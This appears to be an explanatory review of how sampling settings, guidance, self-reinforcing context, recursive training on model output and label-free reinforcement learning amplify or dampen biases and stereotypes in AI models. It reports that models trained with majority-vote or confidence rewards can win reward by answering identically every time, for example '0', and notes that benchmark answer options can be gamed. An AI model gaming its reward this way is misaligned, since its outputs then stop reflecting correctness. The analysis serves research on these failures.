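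Many of the later scores come from multiple-choice versions of the test, in which the options themselves can give away the right answer. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple set of rules could pick the right option in the original version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models scored similarly on both versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on comparing the extra options. But according to *judging by the cover*, a classifier that sees only six surface features of an answer in the new version, such as length and use of negation, is right 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model will avoid myths when it writes its own answers.

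### Guidance in image generators

Image generators have a counterpart to low temperature called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* as a way to get better but less varied pictures, and compared this trade-off to low-temperature sampling.

The method needs a model that can remove noise both with and without a prompt. Developers train one by leaving out the caption for some of the training pictures. To generate a picture, the software runs the model both ways at every step. From each result it works out a score, which is the direction in which to change the picture to make it more probable. Write s(x|y) for the score of picture x with prompt y, and s(x) for the score without a prompt. The guided score is

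s(x|y) + w × [s(x|y) − s(x)]

The part in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes, and w sets how much of it to add. With w = 0, the software follows the prompted model as it is. A higher w moves the picture further towards whatever the prompt makes more likely and away from what the model would draw without one. *Generative Models* (2026) uses λ = 1 + w instead, so a setting of 1 means no extra guidance on the λ scale but a substantial amount on the w scale.

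Mathematically, a score is the slope of the logarithm of a probability. Adding scores therefore corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and subtracting them corresponds to dividing. This suggests that guided pictures should appear with probabilities proportional to

p(x|y)^(1+w) / p(x)^w

Suppose that 70% of a model's pictures of lawyers show men, that half of its pictures of people in general show men and half show women, and that nothing else about the pictures matters. With w = 1, men get a weight of 0.7² / 0.5 = 0.98 and women get 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.18. Men therefore make up 0.98 / 1.16, or 84%, of the guided pictures. This figure depends on the share of men in the model's pictures of people in general.

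| Men among lawyers | Men among people overall | Men among lawyers with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 80% | 58% |

If people overall are 70% male, the same as lawyers in this example, the prompt "lawyer" doesn't change the balance, so guidance has no effect on it. If people overall are 80% male, lawyers are less male than average, and guidance reduces the male majority among them. Low temperature would exaggerate that majority equally in all three cases. Guidance exaggerates what is distinctive of the prompt, which for many stereotyped jobs includes the worker's gender. The effect grows quickly with w. In the evenly split case, w = 3 would make 97% of the lawyers men.

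Real image generators only approximate this formula, so their output doesn't exactly match the proportions in the table. They apply guidance to noisy pictures at every step, and combining the two scores at each noise level isn't the same as adding noise to pictures that already follow the formula.

The formula can also predict too much exaggeration. Seshadri and colleagues found that women made up 10% of engineers both in Stable Diffusion's output and in the training images whose captions had no gender word. If half of people overall were women, the formula predicts that guidance with w = 1 would have cut that 10% to about 1%. Stable Diffusion normally uses guidance, so unless the team switched it off, its effect on gender must have been much weaker than predicted.

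### Changing only the sampling settings

A direct way to measure the effect of sampling is to keep a trained model fixed and change only the sampling. *How I Met Your Bias*, by Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, does this with several image generators. Some of these had learned from pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and the team controlled how often each digit appeared on its matching colour. In one set with two digits, for example, 90% of the pictures had the matching colour. The team could therefore compare the share of matching colours in the output with the exact share in the training pictures.

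The model produced matching colours less often than they appeared in the training data when guidance was low, and more often when it was high. The same model could weaken or amplify a pattern depending on this one setting.

The team reports a similar result for a model trained on pictures of faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. This evidence is less clear because the paper gives the share of training pictures that fitted this pattern as 95% in its description of the data but 99.5% in some of the results. If the higher figure is right, the model had almost no room to amplify the pattern.

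A version with ten digits shows that the effect of guidance depends on how distinctive a pattern is. Under strong guidance, bright colours such as red and green became more common with their own digits, but grey backgrounds disappeared from the nines, although grey was their usual colour. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes colours away from the overall average, which is grey, so a grey background did little to distinguish nines from the average picture.

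The number of steps the software takes to remove the noise also matters. The team used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" in 6 to 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. An automatic rating of picture quality soon stopped improving, but the share of men kept rising.

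This shift is too large to be chance, since even the smallest group had more than 600 usable images. But it doesn't show amplification relative to the training data, because the team had no baseline for lawyers, owing to the mismatch between captions and prompts that Seshadri and colleagues had described. It does mean that two studies of the same model can report different levels of bias just because they used different numbers of steps.

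Roos and colleagues suggest that sampling in few steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some pictures towards rarer kinds, and that later steps clean up the details without changing the kind of picture. They don't test this explanation directly.

They had also expected that adding fresh random noise during generation would produce more of the rare pictures, but more noise led to more pictures that fitted the pattern. They suggest that added noise is more likely to move a picture from the minority to the majority than the reverse, because most paths lead to the majority. That can't be the full explanation. If 90% of pictures are in the majority, noise can be nine times as likely to move a given minority picture as a given majority one and still leave the proportions unchanged, because there are nine times as many majority pictures to move. In theory, a perfect model with very small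 steps would keep this balance, so the rise in bias must also reflect errors in the model or in the steps.

The timing of the noise also mattered. In the experiments with digits, noise changed the result in the middle of the process, while the background colour was emerging but the picture was still too blurred to recognise. It had little effect at the start, before the colour had begun to form, or at the end, when only fine details remained.

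### Feedback within a single text

Generating text can also exaggerate patterns because each token becomes part of the context for the next. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied an extreme case, in which a model writes the same sentence over and over. In the Wikipedia articles they used for training, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. Yet their 750-million-parameter model often fell into repetition when it always picked the most likely next token. After a passage about the Moon, for instance, it wrote that a crater was on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated the sentence until it reached its length limit.

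To find out why, the team took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one up to 100 times in a row and measured the probability the model gave to every token in each copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With more copies, the probability rose further until it levelled off.

Sentences that started out more probable rose in probability faster when repeated. This makes greedy choice especially prone to loops, because it tends to produce probable sentences and then always takes the most likely continuation. Drawing tokens at random helps because it produces less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves less, and gives the model regular chances to leave the loop.

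Part of this behaviour is reasonable. Names and set phrases recur in ordinary writing, and someone who has read the same sentence ten times has good grounds to expect an eleventh. But the model is far too likely to repeat a sentence that has appeared only once. Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to lower a sentence's probability each time it recurred. They studied only repetition in general, so their results don't show how strongly a slur or a stereotype would reinforce itself.

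### Abusive continuations of harmless openings

*RealToxicityPrompts*, a well-known early study of abusive language, seems to show a model making harmless text worse. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split about 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and gave the first halves as prompts to five language models of the time. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using top-p sampling with p = 0.9. An automatic tool then rated how likely readers were to find each text rude or disrespectful, and texts rated 0.5 or higher counted as toxic.

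When GPT-3 generated 25 continuations of a harmless opening, at least one was toxic about half the time. The toxicity rate for individual continuations is much lower. It would be about 2.7% if every opening carried the same risk, but it is probably somewhat higher because some openings are riskier than others.

The openings were also highly unusual. To get enough toxic material, Gehman and colleagues took equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half the full sentences were toxic. Only 22% of the openings were toxic, because the offensive words often came in the second half of the sentence. At least a third of the harmless-looking openings must therefore have come from toxic sentences. A model that continued them exactly as the original writers did would often produce abuse.

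*GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model tested with the same collection, also notes that the way the sentences were selected makes people's continuations of harmless openings unusually toxic. The model's continuations were roughly as toxic as the openings. The paper treats this as an example of language models' wider tendency to follow prompts too closely. The selected sentences can't be used to measure how excessive this tendency is, because their toxicity is usually confined to one half of the sentence.

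Gehman and colleagues' results without any prompt allow a fairer comparison. When GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, generated 25 texts, at least one was toxic a third of the time, which works out at about 1.6% of individual texts. In its training corpus, 4.3% of documents were toxic. The generated texts were 20-token passages, which aren't equivalent to whole documents, but there is no sign in these figures that the model amplified abuse overall.

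### How a skewed prompt passes into the output

A more recent paper, *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025), measures the effect of a skew of known size in the context. It studies models that write artificial records of people, such as rows in a census table. Researchers use such records when they have too little real data. The team gave four open models between 20 and 80 example records and varied the share that described Black people. For each setting, a model wrote 5,000 new records.

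The share of Black people in the output rose roughly in a straight line with their share in the examples. With few examples, the output stayed closer to what the model produced when it had none. With more examples, it moved closer to the prompt. Recasens and colleagues describe this as a mixture of the two. In a simplified form, with b for the model's usual share, e for the share in the examples and α for the influence of the examples, the share in the output is

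(1 − α) × b + α × e

If a pattern usually appeared in 10% of a model's outputs but in 60% of the examples in its prompt, and α, the weight given to those examples, were 0.5, the pattern would appear in 35% of the new outputs. That is more often than usual for the model, but less often than in the prompt. With an α close to 1, the rate would almost match the prompt's.

The models also reproduced links between characteristics. When the team raised the share of high earners among the women in the examples, the models described more women as high earners, while the share among men stayed near 50%. The models even learned a pattern in which Black women and white men earned more than white women and Black men. A check of race or gender alone could miss such a pattern.

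Even if a model's earlier choices make similar ones more likely, this feedback need not exaggerate a pattern on average. Suppose a model is writing a list of fictional surgeons. It starts with a count of seven men and three women, picks each surgeon's gender in proportion to the count, and adds each choice to it. The first surgeon has a 70% chance of being a man. The second has a 73% chance (8/11) if the first was a man and a 64% chance (7/11) if the first was a woman. The share of men will differ between lists, but averaged over many lists, the second surgeon is still a man 70% of the time.

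Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 changes this result. The average share of men is then 84% for the first surgeon, 86% for the second and 87% for the third. Low-temperature sampling makes the first surgeon more likely to be a man, which shifts the context towards men, and the next choice exaggerates that shift again. The same can happen on a larger scale when one model's low-temperature output becomes another model's training data.

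## What happens when models train on model output

A skew that arises in sampling affects only the text or picture being generated, unless another model trains on that output. That model then learns the skewed proportions along with those in human writing. Its own output can shift the proportions again, and the next model may train on that output.

### Chance and sharpening

Proportions can change in this loop even if every model learns its data perfectly. Suppose a pattern appears in 1% of a model's texts, and a developer samples 200 texts at exactly the model's probabilities and trains the next model only on those. Each text has a 99% chance of lacking the pattern, so the chance that all 200 lack it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one in the loop can learn the pattern. With 2,000 texts, the risk falls to about two in a billion.

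A pattern that makes up 1% of the original data can be over- or under-represented in a sample by chance, but its average share over many runs stays at 1%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that if models train on earlier models' output for long enough, they end up producing only one output, and each output's probability of being that one equals its original share. A stereotype that starts at 60%, against 40% for the exception, would take over in 60% of runs and vanish in the rest. Rare patterns usually vanish, whether they are unusual slurs or mentions of female surgeons.

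Sharpening, however, shifts the output towards the majority. With the same 60/40 split and a temperature of 0.8, which raises the odds to the power 1.25, the majority's share of the output is 62%. If a new model learns that split perfectly and the developer samples from it in the same way, the share rises to 65%, and after five rounds it is about 78%. The table compares this invented case with two others, one without sharpening and one in which the original data always makes up half of the corpus.

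| Rounds | Model output only, T = 1 (average) | Model output only, T = 0.8 | Half original data, half output at T = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| 3 | 60% | 69% | 62% |
| 5 | 60% | 78% | 63% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 63% |

Keeping the original data doesn't undo the sharpening, but it stops it from building up. Sharpening favours whichever pattern is already in the majority, harmful or not, so it would strengthen a common stereotype but make a rare insult rarer.

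A learner's own expectations can also push the loop in a consistent direction. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) draw on a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In the theory's mathematical form, a chain of learners who all start with the same expectations drifts towards those expectations, whatever data the first learner saw. In the earlier example, a learner that fell back on a corpus average of 30% women turned a true share of 60% in 50 mentions into an estimate of 45%. If each later learner saw 50 mentions at the previous learner's estimated rate and fell back on the same average, the next two estimates would be 37.5% and about 34%.

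Guo and colleagues tested the theory on two models with seven billion parameters over ten rounds. They started every round from the same base model, so only the data changed. As the theory predicts, rare forms disappeared before common ones, and verbs became more regular. Sharpening probably contributed, because the team normally sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The study measured grammar rather than stereotypes.

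### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues use the term "model collapse" for the damage that builds up when models learn from earlier models' output. Models first lose rare content (early collapse), and later their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data (late collapse). The researchers attribute this mainly to the limited size of each training sample, and secondarily to the limits of the network and its training.

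They demonstrated the effect with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. In each round, a model generated the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block of the articles, and they fine-tuned the next model on this output. When they kept none of the original text, later models became clearly worse at predicting real articles. In the ninth round, one model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor.

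The team generated the text with beam search, which here followed five continuations at once and kept the most probable. This is a strong form of sharpening, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chance. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare content often concerns marginalised groups, but they measured how well the models predicted text, not how the models portrayed people.

Replacing most or all of the human text in every round is also unrealistic, since old web pages don't disappear when new ones go up. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and repeated the process. The models' loss on the original kind of story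 rose from round to round when each new collection replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when it was added to all the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the first round used model output, though from much better models.

A simple linear regression shows why it helps to add each round's synthetic data to the existing data instead of replacing it. If each round replaces the data, the noise from every round counts in full, and the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the noise from round i counts only 1/i² as much, so the error stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. Keeping the original data also matters. If each round trains on a larger but purely synthetic dataset, the noise from round i counts 1/i as much, and the error still grows without limit, although slowly.

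Even with accumulation, the error of an image generator trained on celebrity faces rose slowly in one test. Its later pictures kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. A language model could similarly lose rare content while its average loss stays low.

Researchers disagree about how much original data is enough to prevent collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that collapse tends to happen when training includes too little natural data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a stricter result by Dohmatob and colleagues, who proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error that stops falling can still stay within a fixed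 limit.

### Why faithful sampling limits the feedback

A particular bias may change even when the loss is low. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) study bias directly in *Data Feedback Loops*. In their setup, a model first trains on examples labelled or written by people. In each later round, people and the current model both add new examples, and a new model trains on everything so far.

They illustrate the danger with pictures of female health workers that don't show whether the women are doctors or nurses. In the training data, 67% of these pictures are labelled "nurse". A model that always chooses the most likely label will label every new picture "nurse", and if it labels as many pictures as the dataset already holds, the share of nurses rises to 83%. A model that labels a random 67% of the new pictures "nurse" leaves the share unchanged, though it gets more individual labels wrong.

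Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "uniformly faithful" if the average bias of the models it produces stays within some margin δ of the bias in their training data, whatever labels those data contain. This gives a limit on the whole loop. Suppose that a fraction r of the new data comes from models. The first model's bias is off by at most δ. Its output passes on at most r × δ to the next training set, and the next model adds at most another δ of its own. Over any number of rounds, the total can't exceed

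δ (1 + r + r² + …) = δ / (1 − r)

Bias can grow to at most twice δ if models supply half of the new data, and to at most five times δ if they supply 80%. δ is small when a model has learned its data well and its outputs are sampled according to the probabilities it assigns them, but it is not guaranteed to be small when the model always picks the most likely output.

The experiments mostly fit this account. Taori and Hashimoto trained a classifier on pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. Its share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though models labelled 80% of the new pictures. The classifier always gave its top answer, but networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly can behave like samplers. On ambiguous pictures, their answers vary from one picture to the next in roughly the same proportions as the labels they learned from.

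Gender labels were much less stable. The team used the photographs of activities in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification, and selected the activities where most of the people pictured were women. Women made up 70% of the people in those pictures, but the first model labelled 90% as women, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. With a δ of about 20 points, the formula allows an increase of up to 100 points, so it sets no useful limit. In activities where men were the majority, the share labelled as men also grew.

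For text, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts* and had it complete each sentence from its first half. About 23% of the original completions were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's. After 12 rounds of feedback, that figure was unchanged with top-p sampling and had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. But the text became more repetitive, especially with beam search. The average number of quotation marks per text, a rough sign of repetitive writing, was 0.1 in the original data. It rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with top-p.

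Deliberately overfitting the model, by training it for five times as many steps, kept the quotation marks down to 0.8 even with beam search. But the model then produced less coherent text and copied more of its training data word for word.

### Political news and biographies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, report a case in which repeated training on model output moved a model away from the balance of its original data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then produced a new version of every article by predicting what followed the title and each 64-token block of the text. They trained the next model on those versions and continued for ten rounds. To measure each text's political leaning, they used a classifier trained on other articles from the same kinds of outlet.

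GPT-2 already produced few left-leaning texts before this training. After it had learned from the balanced articles, 54% of its texts leaned right, and six rounds on model output raised that to 68%, where it levelled off. The team tried three remedies:

- **Overfitting**, the method Taori and Hashimoto had used, slowed the drift in early rounds but not in later ones, and made the text worse.
- **Keeping 10% of the real articles** in each round largely prevented collapse and left 42% of texts leaning right after ten rounds.
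- **Accumulating all earlier data** had almost the same effect, with 43% leaning right.

The last two remedies therefore reduced the bias as well as the collapse. Wang and colleagues base their claim that bias can grow without collapse on a second experiment, in which the first model learned only from centrist articles. Keeping 10% of the real articles again prevented collapse, but the share of centrist texts rose from 73% to 88%. This amplified the bias of the first model but not that of the original articles, which were all centrist. The articles the team kept adding back were centrist too, so the later models were moving closer to their data.

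The team also looked for separate causes inside the network. Across 66 versions of the model, weight changes in 3,243 of its 9,216 neurons were correlated with changes in bias, and weight changes in 1,033 were correlated with changes in text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups, which the team took as a sign of distinct mechanisms. But about 364 would be in both by chance if the groups were unrelated, so the overlap suggests that they are unrelated. It doesn't show that different neurons cause each problem, and the team didn't change any neurons to test for cause.

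Two features of the main experiment also make the drift hard to interpret. The team generated all text deterministically, which removes random variation and builds in sharpening. By the tenth round, much of the text was also gibberish. One article mostly repeated the words "the president", and the classifier gave it a 58% chance of leaning right. Scores from a classifier trained on real journalism may not be meaningful for such text.

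The version of GPT-2 in this experiment dates from 2019 and has about 124 million parameters. The results show that a loop can strengthen a leaning that balanced data doesn't contain, at least as measured by this classifier, but they don't establish the size or direction of the effect in a current model. Wang and colleagues cite several studies that found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT and Gemini, so a loop that started from those models might drift left.

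Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used a more recent but still small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They started with 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions. In each round of one set of runs, the model read the first 30 tokens of every biography and wrote the rest. They then trained the model further on the combined text, nearly half of which was human-written.

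To measure bias, researchers had the model pick a person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician, and scored how much its accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession. In these runs, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened to 15.8 while the knowledge score barely moved. But the gap widened most in the fourth round, after the knowledge score had already dropped to 36%. They also cite the model's steadily improving predictions, but they measured these on the model's own latest training text, which may have become easier to predict.

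Other results are mixed. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences over less stereotyped ones ended slightly lower than it began. In another set of runs, the model was given three human-written examples and wrote whole biographies, so all of the new training text was synthetic. The gap widened to 18.8 and then shrank to 13.5, by which time the model scored no better than chance on the knowledge test. Bias grew without severe collapse most clearly in runs where the team trained a fresh copy of the model each round. The gap reached about 18 or 19, while the knowledge score fell only to between 37% and 39%.

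In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found that classifiers trained on synthetic data increasingly favour certain labels over successive generations. This is easy to miss early on, because overall performance can seem to improve while performance on minority groups gets worse.

### When people choose what to keep

Taori and Hashimoto study a setting in which all of a model's output goes back into the data. But people discard most of what image generators and chatbots produce and publish the results they like. This selection can shift the data in the same direction with each round of training, even when the model's output accurately reflects the distribution of its training data.

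Suppose that half of a model's pictures of doctors are glamorous and half are plain. For each request, the model draws two pictures and the user posts one. When the pair contains one of each kind, users choose the glamorous one 60% of the time, so 55% of the posted pictures are glamorous. If the next model trains only on the posted pictures, reproduces that share exactly and has users with the same preferences, the share among its posted pictures rises to 60%. By the fifth round of posting it is 74%, and it would keep rising towards 100% even though users still choose the plain picture from 40% of mixed pairs.

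Ferbach and colleagues (2024), cited by Proskurina and colleagues, prove a general version of this result, in which models trained repeatedly on output that people have selected come to produce what those people prefer. The effect on harmful patterns therefore depends on the selectors. Insults become rarer if the selectors reject them, but female surgeons also become rarer if the selectors find a male surgeon slightly more convincing, even if nobody intends it. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues (2023), mentioned by Wang and colleagues, selecting the better pictures helped image generators keep their quality when they trained on their own output, although variety still suffered.

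### How much of the web is AI text

Three recent studies estimate how much model output a web crawl would now pick up. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran a commercial detector on English-language pages from the Internet Archive. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used an open detector from the same company on pages from Common Crawl. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied that open detector to 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, ran a second detector on the pages with English text, and corrected the results for the detectors' errors.

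| Study | Pages | Share written or edited with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published, English, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those published since ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |

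New pages contain much more AI text than the web as a whole, because many older pages predate chatbots. That explains the difference between 10% and 35%, but not between 10% and 33%, since the 10% and 33% figures both cover old and new English pages. Visokay and colleagues point out that the 10% figure is a raw count of pages that one detector flagged. The studies may also differ in how much AI editing a page needs to be counted. Even so, a threefold gap leaves the true share uncertain.

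Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share has been growing by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. AI text appears on 30% of pages on .com sites but only 6% of those on government and university sites. It is more than twice as common on the least-linked sites as on the most-linked ones (27.5% against 11.6%), so a developer who favours well-linked sites would collect less of it. A quality filter could have the opposite effect if, like the one for Olmo 3, it was trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good text.

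Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages on the web resembled each other more in meaning than human pages did, and scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text became more common. Much of this text probably comes from chatbots that developers have trained to be polite, so a model that learns from it may pick up its cheerfulness and uniformity more than any abuse it contains.

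If models wrote 35% of all new text, any bias could grow by at most about 1.5 times what a single round can add, according to Taori and Hashimoto's formula. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that there is a single model, that the share of model output stays constant, and that nobody selects what goes online.

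## What happens when a model rewards its own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For maths problems, software can set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known solution. Known solutions are expensive to collect and become harder to find as models approach expert level. Label-free reinforcement learning instead rewards the model when its answers match each other or when it is confident. In pretraining, exaggerating a pattern raises the loss, but this method doesn't check answers against anything outside the model, and the model gets the highest reward by giving the same answer every time.

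### Rewarding the most common answer

The usual method is a majority vote. The model answers the same question several times. Software extracts the final answer from each attempt and treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Suppose a question has one right answer and one popular wrong answer, and the model gives the right one 30% of the time. With three attempts, the right answer wins the vote if it appears at least twice, which has a probability of

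0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216

The right answer therefore wins about 22% of the votes, and training rewards the wrong answer in the other 78%. More attempts make this worse. With 64 attempts, the right answer would win fewer than one vote in a thousand.

The result depends on the wrong answers agreeing with each other. If the other 70% were spread evenly over seven mistakes, the right answer would be the most common, and with enough attempts it would win almost every vote. Majority voting therefore works well when the mistakes vary, but badly when many attempts share the same misconception.

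Rewarding the model according to the votes changes its log-odds of giving the right answer, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that it does so. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the average change for a simple form of reinforcement learning. Rewarding a right answer raises the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, and rewarding a wrong one lowers them in proportion to p. The table applies this to the example, leaving out the learning rate.

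| Right answers out of three | Probability at p = 0.3 | Change in log-odds | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 1 − p = 0.70 | +0.019 |
| 2 | 18.9% | ⅔(1 − p) = 0.47 | +0.088 |
| 1 | 44.1% | −⅔p = −0.20 | −0.088 |
| 0 | 34.3% | −p = −0.30 | −0.103 |

The two middle rows cancel out for any p, which leaves the cases where all three attempts agree:

p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

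At p = 0.3 this is −0.084, so the right answer becomes less likely. Training pushes the model towards the right answer when p is above one half and towards the wrong one when p is below it. At exactly one half the average change is zero, but this balance is unstable because a chance movement to either side makes the next push in that direction more likely. With correct labels, the average change would be p(1 − p), which is positive on both sides of one half. Ding shows that, with three attempts, two other common ways of scaling the rewards change the speed of the process but not its direction.

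### Early gains, then collapse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are rewards that software can check. Such training often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the current model. With a majority-vote reward, the ideal update under this penalty multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1, three such updates raise an answer's probability from 55% to 77%, 90% and then 96%. Real training goes only part of the way with each update. If the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that rewards based on the model's confidence sharpen its answers in a similar way.

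They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one experiment, they trained it on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 problems, training only made the model more certain of the answer it had favoured at the start, right or wrong. On the other three, its favoured answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

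When the team used majority voting on about 17,000 problems, the model at first improved as much as it did with correct answers, and sometimes more. Later its agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. The most stable settings the team found delayed this collapse until about 1,000 updates but didn't prevent it. He and colleagues call this "model collapse" too, but it happens within one training run rather than over generations of models. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of agreement without accuracy, in which a model answers "0" to every maths problem, so "0" wins every vote.

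Confidence rewards caused failures of their own. One such reward was the probability of the whole answer, which favours short answers because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. Others favoured low average uncertainty per token, which the model could achieve by repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict.

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 updates on each set. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, every run with 512 problems collapsed and none with 32 did.

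They then picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers but still improved on two separate sets of competition problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's answers to those particular problems without changing its general behaviour much. This could explain why training didn't collapse, but not why the model got better at other problems. They propose that it got better because it became more decisive in general, which helps wherever its favoured answer is right.

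### Why more problems can make it worse

The formula for a single question can't explain why the size of the training set matters. Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters. In a simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The log-odds of "yes" for problem i are uᵢ + λv, where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v belongs to all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared influence. In a language model, v could be a tendency towards short answers or a particular number. Write F for the average change p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is now the probability of "yes". With N problems and a learning rate of η, each update changes the log-odds for problem i by an average of

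(η / N) × F for problem i + ηλ² × the average of F over all problems

The left-hand part shrinks as N grows because it comes from the problem's own parameter, which is updated only when that problem comes up. The right-hand part comes from the shared parameter, which is updated on every problem, so this part doesn't shrink.

If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", their effects on the shared parameter cancel out. But random sampling soon tilts the parameter slightly, say towards "yes". While the model is undecided on the problems, this tilt strengthens the push from those that lean towards "yes" and weakens the push from the rest, so the tilt grows. With three attempts per problem, "undecided" means that the probability of answering "yes" is between 21% and 79%. Problems outside that range counteract the tilt. With more problems, each one takes longer to leave the range,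 so the tilt has more time to grow. Above a critical number of problems, the model gives the same answer to all of them.

Ding tested this in simulations where the majority answer was initially right for 80% of problems. With one choice of λ, the critical number was about 536. Well above that number, agreement rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance. This critical number is close to the threshold in He and colleagues' experiments, but the match is weak support because other values of λ gave critical numbers from 60 to 5,750.

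Ding ran a better test of cause on a small Transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, Ding made any push towards the same answer on every input cancel out. That version collapsed only when Ding restored a shared push. An ordinary version collapsed more often when there were more training problems and when the starting model was less certain.

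The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Predictions based on measurements of the network before reward training were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although the theory predicted it would almost never do so. Ding also tried an extra reward for keeping the two answers balanced overall. This stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding didn't test any pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of what happened to Qwen.

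### When wrong votes cancel out

Shared parameters can also make majority voting work better than the three-attempt calculation suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a model with four billion parameters on majority votes for 20 updates. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems that weren't used for training. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as they would expect just from sampling the answers again.

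Their explanation depends on each update combining many problems, 256 in this case. They estimate that in batches of 64 to 128, a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A single wrong vote therefore does little damage, but many can do much more if they push the parameters in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to a hundred times the size of one, while a hundred in unrelated directions typically add up to only about ten times.

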